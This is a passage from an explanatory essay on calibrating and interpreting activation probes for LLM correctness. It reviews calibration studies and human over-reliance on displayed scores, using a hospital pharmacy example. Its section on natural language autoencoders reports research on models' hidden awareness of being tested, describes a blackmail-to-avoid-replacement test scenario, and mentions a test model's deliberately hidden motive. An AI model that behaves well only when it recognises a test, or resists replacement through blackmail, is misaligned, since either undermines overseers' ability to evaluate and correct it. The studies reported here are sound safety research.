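ECE ranks the second estimator last, although that estimator separates right outputs from wrong ones perfectly. EURO ranks all four sensibly, but so does the Brier score, which dates from 1950. When half the outputs are right, the average EURO is exactly 1 minus the Brier score. A right output with score p loses an average of (1 − p)²/2 across all thresholds, and a wrong one loses p²/2. These losses are half the squared errors in the Brier score. EURO mainly adds a breakdown by threshold, so a hospital can look only at the thresholds that suit its stakes.

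### Balanced tests and rare errors

A score can be well calibrated on a test set and badly calibrated in a hospital where errors are less common. For this calculation, it is easier to go back to the chance that an answer is wrong. If the score was calibrated on a set in which half the answers were wrong, the correction is

odds of an error in use = odds from the score × (odds of an error in use before seeing the score / odds of an error in the test set).

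On a balanced set, the last figure is 1. A score of 0.31 gives odds of 0.31/0.69 = 0.449. If 2% of the hospital's answers are wrong, the odds before seeing the score are 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204. Multiplying the two odds gives 0.0092, or about a 0.9% chance that the answer is wrong.

| Score from a balanced set | Chance of an error if 20% are wrong | Chance of an error if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 10% | 0.9% |
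| 0.50 | 20% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 69% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 67% |

If a pharmacist's check costs £10 and an error costs £1,000, the hospital should release an answer unchecked when its chance of being wrong is below 1%. If a score of 0.31 is read as a 31% chance of error, the pharmacist should check the dose. But if the score came from a balanced test set, where half the answers are wrong, the chance of error after correcting for the actual error rate is just low enough to release the order.

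The mistake is more dangerous when wrong answers are more common in use than they were in calibration. If a probe was calibrated where 2% of answers were wrong, a score of 1% chance of error would mean 11% on a ward where 20% were wrong. This correction assumes that only the share of wrong answers has changed and that right and wrong answers each still score as they did before, which fails if a new kind of wrong answer appears.

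### Medical probes before and after correction

Mishra and colleagues measured both calibration and ranking in their study of medical exam questions. The raw probe scores had a mean expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.341 across four models and four writing styles. A common rule of thumb is that scores with an ECE below 0.05 are well calibrated.

This poor calibration is unsurprising given how the probes were trained. Each probe learned from 800 statements, but each activation contained between 2,304 and 4,096 numbers. With more numbers than examples, a linear probe can almost always find weights that separate the training set perfectly. Further training then pushes the scores closer to 0 or 1, and only a penalty on large weights limits this. On new questions, many scores are still close to 0 or 1, and many of those are wrong.

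They tried two standard corrections, both of which use labelled examples that the probe hasn't seen. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve. In its usual form, it takes the number z that the probe computes before squeezing it into the range from 0 to 1, and replaces the score with

sigmoid(a × z + c),

choosing a and c to fit the labels. With a = 0.4 and c = 0, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.86 and a score of 0.9 becomes 0.71. With so few quantities to fit, Platt scaling can work with little data, but it can't correct errors that don't follow its curve.

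Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never falls as the score rises. It sorts the examples by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the share of right answers would otherwise fall. If answers scoring 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 are wrong, right, wrong and right, it merges the middle two, and the corrected scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The steps can follow any rising shape, but in this example the method assigns a probability of 1 to every answer scoring above 0.8 on the basis of only four examples.

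This table gives the mean ECE in each writing style.

| Writing style | Raw score | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook prose | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient's language | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical notes | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Casual writing | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Mean | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

Mishra and colleagues suggest that isotonic regression did worse because it overfitted. The correction set held about 50 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and these roughly 100 statements are a small sample for fitting a step function. But isotonic regression did nearly as well as Platt scaling on textbook prose with a sample of that size, so something besides sample size must have made the other styles harder.

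The test half was equally small, which limits what the corrected figures can show. If 100 statements are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin has ten, and the share of right answers in a bin will often miss its true value by 10 or 15 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated score would then have an ECE of about 0.10 by chance alone, or somewhat less if the scores were concentrated in a few bins. Averaging over several models doesn't remove this error, because ECE counts every gap as positive. The 0.086 on textbook prose could therefore come from a well-calibrated score, and a test this small would almost never give a result below 0.05. The raw 0.341 is far too large to be due to chance alone.

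Writing style also changed the scale of the scores. For Llama-3-8B, the cutoff that best separated right from wrong answers was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patients' language, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on casual writing. A nurse who types "pt w/ CKD" instead of a full sentence could move an answer's score across the pharmacy's threshold without changing the answer's chance of being right.

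Correcting scores afterward can't repair a bad ranking. On one statistics question, a probe gave the wrong answer a score of 1.000 and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which are less extreme, but the wrong answer still ranked higher. Building calibration into training may work better. According to Mishra and colleagues, an earlier method called PING did this, with a reported ECE reduction of up to 96% on one of the same exam collections.

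### Forecasting probes

Sarfati and colleagues reported much better results. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, reads a question about a future event and some news articles, reasons in writing, and gives an answer and a probability. Its prompt explains that its reward depends on a Brier rule, which favors accurate probabilities. The model was still overconfident. In one set of tests, its stated confidence averaged about 50%, but it was right about 37% of the time, whether its sampling was nearly deterministic or fairly random.

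The chosen probe reads the model's reasoning at layer 21 of 36. It measures how pairs of learned features rise and fall together over the tokens, instead of averaging activations. On 3,020 answers to 302 questions, its ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. The AUROCs were nearly identical, at 0.756 and 0.758, so the two ranked answers about equally well, but the probe's scores were closer to the observed accuracy.

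They repeated the comparison on questions from other news sources, on two larger models from the GLM family, and on competition maths. In the maths tests, they recalibrated the output-side signals with isotonic regression to make them stronger baselines for the probe.

| Setting | ECE of the probe | ECE of the output-side signal |
|---|---|---|
| Main forecasting test | 0.044 | 0.093 (stated confidence) |
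| Sky Sports questions | 0.064 | 0.089 (stated confidence) |
| Al Jazeera questions | 0.140 | 0.178 (stated confidence) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasting | 0.054 | 0.287 (stated confidence) |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasting | 0.102 | 0.255 (stated confidence) |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 0.083 | 0.270 (token probability, recalibrated) |
| Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence, maths | 0.143 | 0.125 (stated confidence, recalibrated) |

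The probe does better than stated confidence in every row but the last, but the comparison in the forecasting rows is not quite fair, because the probe learned from thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while the stated confidence came straight from the model. Anyone with those labels could also correct the stated confidence, for example by reading 0.93 as 0.70 and 0.75 as 0.44. Since the two signals rank the main test's answers equally well, the corrected confidence might have done about as well as the probe there. In the last row, where the model had learned to state its confidence and the researchers then corrected that confidence, the probe had a worse ECE but still ranked answers better (0.929 versus 0.865).

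Sarfati and colleagues also appear to have chosen the layer and type of probe on the same 302 questions that produced the 0.044, which may make that result look slightly better than it is. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Eternis, which built the forecaster, and Goodfire's AI research agent ran the experiments with human feedback. Still, the large gaps on the GLM models, where they chose the layer on separate data, suggest that the advantage over uncorrected stated confidence is real.

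Even an ECE of 0.044 might be too high for the pharmacy. If that gap applied to answers scoring 0.99, about 5.4% of them would be wrong instead of 1%. Releasing one would then cost £54 on average, while a check costs £10. ECE is an average over all scores, so it doesn't show how large the gap is at the hospital's threshold.

Opposite errors in different groups can also cancel out. If nine in ten of the answers that score 0.9 are about adults, and 95% of those are right but only 45% of the rest are, then the bin is 90% right and adds nothing to the ECE.

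### Correcting the output probability instead

Subramani and colleagues used labels both to train a readout on activations and to correct the probability that the model assigned to its whole output. They compared the readout with that probability before and after correction. One of their corrections, kernel regression, is based on how often outputs with similar probabilities were right in the training data.

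The readout, called ACUTE, was a random forest rather than a linear probe. It averaged the votes of 500 small decision trees and used the raw output probability as an extra input, so the results don't cleanly separate the contribution of the activations from that of the output.

The three tasks were multiple-choice questions, calls to software tools, and short summaries of scientific papers. This table averages results over six models. The calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins, and the ACUTE version here uses the middle layers.

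| Task | Measure | Raw probability | Corrected probability | ACUTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Calibration error | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | Average EURO | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Tool calls | Calibration error | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Tool calls | Average EURO | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Summaries | Calibration error | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Summaries | Average EURO | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

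On tool calls, the corrected probability led to clearly worse decisions than the score that used activations, even though its calibration error was slightly lower (the difference was not statistically significant). Its error was low because it gave most outputs a score near the base rate, like the program that always answers 0.5. The activations helped distinguish good calls from bad ones, which mattered more than the small loss in calibration.

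On summaries, the activations added almost nothing. At high-stakes thresholds, every method, including the raw probability, scored 0.92, which is probably what a system would get by rejecting every summary. Subramani and colleagues also judged whether a summary was "right" by how much its wording overlapped with a reference summary, so the probability of being right in that sense isn't the one a reader cares about.

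Platt scaling or a similar correction can also be applied to ACUTE's scores, which generally lowered their calibration error further without making decisions worse. A hospital with labelled answers could start by correcting the token probabilities, which may be all it needs, and then test whether adding activations improves its decisions.

### Why the studies disagree

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, varied some of the conditions that differ between these studies. Five open models answered factual recall, logic and maths questions, and probes estimated whether each answer was right. With 600 training examples, linear probes had an average ECE of 0.104 on facts, 0.153 on logic and 0.224 on maths. Small neural networks with one hidden layer did far worse, at 0.331, 0.451 and 0.481.

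The flexible networks probably overfitted, which is a good reason to prefer a linear probe when labels are scarce. But it doesn't show that linear probes are always better calibrated. Sarfati and colleagues had tens of thousands of training questions, and their best-calibrated probe was one of their more elaborate ones.

More training data helped in Kale's experiments too. For probes applied after the answer, the average ECE fell from about 0.25 with 25 examples to 0.17 with 500. But a related readout was less well calibrated on a different dataset from the same field, where its average ECE was 0.27, compared with 0.19 on the kind of questions it was trained on.

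| Study | Examples for training the probe | Share of right answers in the test | ECE before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues, medical exams | 800 | 50% | 0.341 |
| Kale, linear probes | 600 | 35% to 65% | 0.104 to 0.224 |
| Sarfati and colleagues, main forecaster | Tens of thousands | Whatever the model achieved | 0.044 |
| Sarfati and colleagues, GLM models | 11,835 | Whatever the model achieved | 0.054 and 0.102 |

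The number of examples explains part of the pattern, but Kale's probes did better than the medical probes with fewer examples. Kale first compressed each activation to 128 numbers, which gave the probe several examples per weight and made the training set harder to separate. Sarfati and colleagues also stopped training when the penalty on held-out questions was lowest, which discourages extreme scores. The medical average covers three writing styles that were new to the probe, while most of the other figures come from questions like those in training. Given these differences, a large gap is unsurprising, but no study varied them one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

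Kale's comparison of probes with stated confidence is biased in favour of the probes. To keep the test set from being too one-sided, Kale capped both right and wrong answers at 65% of it. A model that is right 90% of the time and states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if right answers are removed until they make up only 65% of the test set, the model looks overconfident by 25 percentage points. A probe trained on similarly filtered data learns the new rate, so it doesn't look overconfident in this way. This may explain part of the probes' lead over stated confidence, which was 0.17 on facts and 0.06 on maths.

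Kale's main aim was to get a calibrated score before the model answers. The method first trains a probe on activations from after the answer. It then trains a second readout to predict that probe's score from activations before the answer, instead of training it directly on correct and incorrect labels. On factual questions, this lowered the ECE from 0.161 to 0.133, about halfway to the 0.104 of the probe that saw the answer. The first probe's graded scores may help because a score such as 0.6 shows that an attempt could have gone either way, which a label for a single attempt can't show.

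### This answer or this question

A calibrated probability can tell the nurse how likely the answer in front of her is to be correct, or how often the assistant would get her question right if she asked it repeatedly. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call the first "response calibration" and the second "capability calibration". The two are the same if the model always gives the same answer, but they can differ for most language models, which choose their words partly at random.

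Suppose the assistant answers 350 mg, the correct dose, in seven attempts out of ten and 200 mg in the other three. Its capability on this question is 0.7. A readout applied before the answer could give 0.7 and be perfectly calibrated over many such questions. But once the assistant has written "200 mg", the pharmacy wants to know whether that dose is right, and 0.7 is a poor estimate of the probability that it is.

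Yang and colleagues show how the two kinds of error are related. If μ is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, then for a score that depends only on the question,

capability Brier score = expected response Brier score − average of μ(1 − μ).

In the example, a score of 0.7 has an expected response Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Since μ(1 − μ) is also 0.21, the capability Brier score is 0. All of the apparent error comes from variation in the assistant's answers, so reducing it would require a readout specific to the particular answer rather than a better estimate of the assistant's ability on the question.

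Capability is the right target for other decisions, such as how many attempts to pay for. If each attempt independently has probability μ of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is 1 − (1 − μ)^k. For μ = 0.7, two attempts give a 91% chance. Yang and colleagues trained probes to estimate μ and used them to predict success within 64 attempts on a set of maths problems. For all three models tested, the probe's predictions had a smaller squared error than predictions based on knowing whether one sampled answer was right. For gpt-oss-20b, the error was 0.0028 with the probe and 0.0440 with the single answer.

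A single right-or-wrong mark provides that certainty, so anyone who wants a question-level probability should mark several attempts at each question. The pharmacy also has to find someone to choose the right attempt.

### Limiting errors without probabilities

A hospital that can't get calibrated scores can still limit its errors by choosing a threshold on labelled examples. Conformal risk control is one way to do this. In its simplest form, it counts an error whenever the system releases a wrong answer. With n labelled examples, the hospital picks the loosest threshold at which

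(wrong answers released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the maximum error rate.

With 999 examples and a maximum of 1%, the threshold may release at most nine wrong answers. The chance of releasing a wrong answer to the next question is then at most 1%. This is true however badly calibrated the scores are, because the method uses only their order, so squaring every score would not change which answers it releases.

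The guarantee can be weaker than it sounds. If 20 of the 999 answers are wrong and the scores are random, the hospital could release about 450 answers before it reached nine errors, and it would meet the 1% limit. But nine errors in 450 is 2%, the same error rate as with no readout. The limit holds only because the hospital withholds more than half of the answers. To limit errors among the answers it releases, it would need the more cautious method that Salem and colleagues describe.

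The 1% is also an average over the different sets of examples the hospital might have collected, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that lets through more than 1%.

Both methods assume that the labelled examples and the new questions are interchangeable, which is true if they come independently from the same mix of cases. The assumption fails if the children's ward starts using the assistant after the hospital has set its threshold, as it did when Salem and colleagues changed the mix of questions. The scores may not show that it has failed. Retrying rejected answers also breaks the assumption, unless the labelled examples went through the same retries.

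A fixed error limit counts all released errors equally. A wrong dose of an antacid counts as much as a wrong dose of a blood thinner, even though the second could kill the patient and the first might only disturb her sleep. The hospital can assign a larger loss to dangerous errors, or set a separate threshold for each group of drugs if it has enough labelled answers for each group. With calibrated probabilities, it could judge each order as it arrived by the probability of an error and the harm that error could do, but it would need the same labelled answers to check the calibration.

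## How much authority a readout is given

A readout's authority is the weight it receives in a decision. The last of the five premises is that people who act on a readout give it the weight its error rates justify. Even a well-calibrated score can do harm if people treat it as stronger evidence than it is.

The readout in the earlier example flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. A flag is therefore 16 times as likely on a wrong answer as on a right one, and it should multiply the odds of an error by 16. If 2% of answers are wrong, a flag raises the chance of an error to about 25%. A pharmacist who treats a flagged dose as 99% certain to be wrong is multiplying the odds by about 4,850. To justify that much weight at the same detection rate, the readout would need a false-alarm rate below 0.02%. The absence of a flag should divide the odds of an error by a little under five, which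 is far from enough to prove the dose right.

The same arithmetic shows how to combine a flag with other evidence. Suppose the pharmacist looks up the dose, and her lookup confirms 99% of right doses and 1% of wrong ones. A confirmation then divides the odds of an error by 99. If the lookup's errors are independent of the readout's, a flagged dose that she has confirmed has a 0.33% chance of being wrong, compared with 0.43% for an unflagged dose that nobody looked up. If she still cancels the order because of the flag, she is giving the readout more weight than the lookup, which is better evidence.

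### Why a readout might get too much weight

Developers tend to name readouts after what they hope to detect, as Azaria and Mitchell did when they put "lying" in their title. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announces a tool that describes activations in words, is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". A nurse who sees "lie probability: 0.8" will probably draw a stronger conclusion than one who sees "similarity to answers written under a dishonest instruction: 0.8".

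The closest evidence that a detector's name could affect how much people rely on it comes from research on how models word their doubts. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. That experiment didn't vary a detector's name, so it makes the effect plausible but doesn't confirm it.

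A probe's score can reflect the model's own wrong estimate of whether its answer is correct, even though the score seems to bypass the model's written output. Where a score comes from is therefore a poor guide to how much weight it deserves. But a pharmacist who sees a red box next to a dose may know only that the warning came from inside the model, because the vendor knows the false-alarm rate and the box doesn't show it.

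*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) reviews the research on reliance and concludes that numeric confidence and feature-based explanations don't dependably help people judge when to rely on a system, and can make over-reliance worse. Technical training may not protect people from this. One of the studies the review cites, Kaur et al. (2020), examined how data scientists use interpretability tools.

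Automation bias is psychologists' term for the general tendency to follow a machine's recommendation over other evidence. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) roughly estimates how often over-reliance contributes to reported failures. It used three language models to classify 1,339 entries in a database of AI incidents by their titles and descriptions, and all three agreed that 147 of them (11%) involved over-reliance. The database collects cases that went wrong, so this figure can't show how common over-reliance is in ordinary use.

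Both the engineer who designs the pharmacy's system and the pharmacist who uses it can give the readout too much weight. The engineer does so if she sets a bad threshold, but she sets it once, knowing the error rates, and can test it on stored answers. The pharmacist decides how to respond to each flag under time pressure, usually without knowing the error rates. The evidence is much more encouraging about people who design these systems than about people who see the flags.

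### What people do with a displayed score

Several participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) suggested that a chatbot should show its confidence beside each answer. The experiments below all showed people output-side signals or invented scores, not activation readouts, so how far their results apply to a probe is partly a guess.

Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people who did not work in medicine eight difficult medical questions each. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong, and could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words.

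| Display | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often, 73.0% of the time instead of 67.4%. The increase was about as large when the model was wrong as when it was right, so the shading didn't help people answer correctly. The differences in accuracy between the four groups were not statistically significant. Perhaps people agreed more often because they assumed the unshaded words had passed a check.

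Scores for each step didn't raise agreement, but people who saw them clicked on fewer links and searched the web on about 25% of questions instead of 34%. This is the more worrying result for a hospital, because a pharmacist who judges a dose from the display may not open the drug reference.

The study is a weaker test of whether good uncertainty scores improve decisions, because the researchers deliberately used ordinary scores, which are often overconfident. Better scores might have raised accuracy. The researchers also computed the scores differently for each display, so some of the differences between displays may come from the scores rather than the level of detail.

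People can learn to correct a badly calibrated score with enough practice. In Li and Steyvers's *Learning to Trust* (2026), 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that claim. They judged whether the AI was right and were immediately told the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the confidence score could help them.

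| Type of score | Accuracy in rounds 1–10 | Accuracy in rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI is wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Overconfidence did little lasting damage. The reversed score was much harder to learn. Over the last 20 rounds, 44% of the group given it were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with under 15% in the other groups. Reversed scores occur in practice, for example in some of the honesty probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested on role-play.

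A pharmacist would find it much harder to learn this way. The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, so participants saw about 25 errors in 50 rounds. If 2% of the assistant's answers are wrong, she would have to see about 1,250 answers to encounter as many errors, and she might not discover some of those errors for weeks, if ever. The participants also had no other information to consider, so the experiment can't show whether a score would have led them to ignore better evidence.

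A score may not improve many decisions, even if people understand it perfectly. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which showing people the system's confidence brought their trust closer to the system's accuracy but didn't make their decisions more accurate. People couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. For example, a pharmacist who knows that three in ten doses with a score of 0.31 are wrong still has to find out which ones are wrong.

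People's reported trust is also a poor guide to what they do. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 participants used an interface that showed the evidence for each claim in an answer. They reported trusting the language model less than with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.6), whichever explanation they saw. A hospital should therefore look at what nurses do when a flag is wrong, rather than rely on a survey in which they say they treat flags with caution.

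### Routing by a score without showing it

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested the same kind of score both when a designer used it and when a viewer saw it. People and an AI fact-checker judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of its usable verdicts that agreed with the majority. This measure came from the fact-checker's outputs and was fairly well calibrated.

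The researchers first used the score only for routing. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise took the majority verdict of several people. Accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for people alone. People handled only 280 sentences, but they were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI, which added about 30 correct verdicts. The researchers chose 0.62 because it was among the thresholds that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

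They then showed people different parts of the fact-checker's work on the doubtful sentences. When people saw its verdict and its confidence, they did worse than unassisted people on the sentences the AI got wrong. The AI's confidence on all these sentences was 62% or less, and the interface described even 65% as "low", so a low score didn't stop people from following a bad verdict. Showing the verdict without the confidence score caused no statistically significant harm, though this doesn't establish that adding the score did harm.

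The display that worked best showed only search results and quotations from web pages, without the verdict, the reasoning or the score. With it, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). When people using this display handled the doubtful sentences, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

This suggests that the pharmacy's system could use the probe to decide which orders go to the pharmacist, then show her the drug's reference sheet instead of the 0.31. The participants were online workers checking general facts, so the hospital would have to test this on its own staff. One risk of quoting evidence, which *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, is that citations can increase people's trust in an answer even when the citations support it only weakly.

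### Readouts in the form of sentences

It is harder to decide how much weight to give a readout that arrives as a sentence. A description such as "the model suspects that this dose is too high" makes claims about the dose and about the model's state, and it comes without a probability for either. Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, the tool behind Anthropic's announcement, produce descriptions of this kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them as follows:

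1. Run some text through the target model, which stays unchanged, and save the activation at one token.
2. Insert the activation into the prompt of a second copy of the model, the verbaliser, in place of a word. The verbaliser writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give only the description to a third, shortened copy, the reconstructor, which turns it back into a list of numbers.
4. Measure the squared distance between this list and the original activation. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the distance, and reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small one.

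If h is the activation, the error is

‖h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))‖².

The researchers' NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8 on reconstruction, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect.

Without preparation, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained it on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and they acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". The verbaliser's descriptions sound like reports of thoughts at least partly because it learned from texts written that way.

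Reconstruction doesn't directly reward true descriptions. Suppose the activation is (3, 1), and the reconstructor produces (2.9, 1.1) from an accurate description and (2.9, 0.9) from one with an invented detail. The squared distance from the activation is 0.02 in both cases, so the verbaliser gets the same reward. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally that a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

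*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor of one publicly released natural language autoencoder to compare pairs of descriptions. The description that produced a reconstruction closer to the real activation won. An activation's own description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against a copy of itself with one claim made false, it won only 60.2% of the time, which isn't clearly better than chance given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

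The test assumes that the verbaliser's original description was true, so errors in the originals may account for some of the losses. But a human reader has less information than this judge, because the reader never sees the real activation. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence for any single claim, yet according to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), it is the main criterion NLA users apply.

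Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their verbalisers made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. One description of a couplet about a rabbit quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. All of these checks concern claims about the text, which are easier to verify than claims about the model's reasoning because anyone can compare them with the text itself.

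Later work has reduced the errors. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, which made the claims substantially more accurate. When they applied the same pressure throughout training, the descriptions became vague, and vague claims are less likely to be false. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead changed the training goal so that a description has to account for a range of possible activations. They report that this curbed the growth of false claims.

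Bazzani and Mossing also found that an NLA's descriptions can become less useful while its reconstruction keeps improving. After early gains, their NLAs became worse at revealing how a model had solved a maths problem and which historical period it had inferred for a text.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Anthropic has used NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well only because it has recognised the test. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was going to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

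Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this more widely by generating descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript. They counted a transcript as test-aware if a grading model found awareness of being tested in any of the 50 descriptions. By this measure, Anthropic reports awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned being tested in those transcripts. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and below 1% in ordinary conversations.

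A transcript counts as test-aware if any one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so even a small error rate can greatly inflate the count. If 0.5% of descriptions wrongly mentioned a test, and these errors were independent, errors alone would make 22% of transcripts count as test-aware. The low figure for ordinary conversations shows that the error rate there is below 0.5%. It could be higher on benchmark questions, which look like tests whether or not the model represents them as tests.

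The researchers couldn't observe what Claude believed, so they looked for corroboration of their measure in three ways. They compared its values on tests and in real use, steered Claude's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic. The measure was higher on many tests than in real use, and it moved with the steering. On the rewritten prompts, it was lower or unchanged, though several of the differences were within noise.

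This is good evidence that the measure responds to something connected with testing, but it is less clear that it responds to Claude suspecting a test. The activation may record only that a question is formatted like an exam, and the verbaliser may infer a test from that. A more realistic prompt would then lower the measure even if Claude had suspected nothing. The researchers tried to make their grader ignore descriptions of format, and acknowledge that a verbaliser could infer more than the activation contains.

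They also don't claim that the measure is calibrated. A figure of 20% doesn't mean that Claude believes it is in a test 20% of the time. In the blackmail scenario, the measure was lower than the rate at which Claude openly mentioned a test, apparently because it sampled only 50 tokens of a long response. They recommend using the measure to compare tests or conditions, which is about as much as this evidence supports.

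A single striking word in a description can mislead more easily than a rate. In one case, a user asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer, so the researchers took the references as a sign that the model had registered a mismatch. An auditor in a hurry might have concluded instead that Claude had planned to mislead the user. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence an output, supported the simpler explanation that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool and relied on that answer.

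### The cost of ignoring a readout

People can also give a readout too little weight. Most of the flags in the pharmacy example are false, so a busy pharmacist may start to click past them. If she ignores half of them at random, the hospital's total cost at the earlier prices rises from £46,500 to £123,250.

Jain and colleagues saw this error too. On the doubtful sentences where the AI was right, people never got above 86% accuracy, even when they could see its verdict and reasoning. The displays that led to the fewest of these errors also misled people the most when the AI was wrong. Training hospital staff to distrust flags may therefore only replace one kind of error with the other.

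NLA descriptions include some false details, but they still gave Anthropic's researchers a useful lead. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language repeatedly, well before any of it appeared in the answer, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the reply in the original language. The descriptions only had to suggest where to look, because the researchers could confirm the cause in the training data.

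Anthropic reports that an automated auditor with NLAs found a test model's deliberately hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% without NLAs. A tool that fails in most attempts can still be worth using if someone checks its output.

### Matching weight to evidence

A vendor can make over-reliance less likely by publishing the readout's error rates at the threshold in use, the test data, the share of wrong answers in that data, and the results for groups such as children. These figures matter because many flags may not point to real errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 flags raised on answers about heart disease by an automatic checker, which was not an activation readout. Only 284 (47%) were real hallucinations. Another 235 were the checker's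 mistakes, and the rest came from differences between sources or between versions of a guideline.

The pharmacist needs a shorter version next to the flag, such as "about one in four flagged answers is wrong". Li and Steyvers's results suggest that practice on known cases, with immediate feedback, would help her more than a warning. But if half the practice answers are wrong, she also has to know that 2% are wrong in real use, or she will learn to expect far too many errors.

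The name of a readout should describe its labels. "Pharmacist-mark score" is a dull but accurate name for the dosing probe, and it leads readers to ask which pharmacists marked which answers. Likewise, "verbaliser's description" is safer than "the model's thoughts".

Before taking a major step, the hospital should look for a second signal that is wrong in different cases. With the example's error rates, one flag raises the chance of an error from 2% to 25%, and a second flag from an independent readout raises it to 84%. If both readouts follow the same internal judgement, the chance stays at 25%. The cardiology audit falls between these extremes. Of the items the checker flagged in all four arms of the study, 56.4% were real hallucinations, compared with 26.0% of those flagged in only one.

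The order in which the pharmacist sees the evidence may also matter. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on bad advice when they had to decide for themselves before seeing it. The pharmacist could write down the dose she expects before opening the assistant's answer, though this takes time and may be practical only for dangerous drugs.

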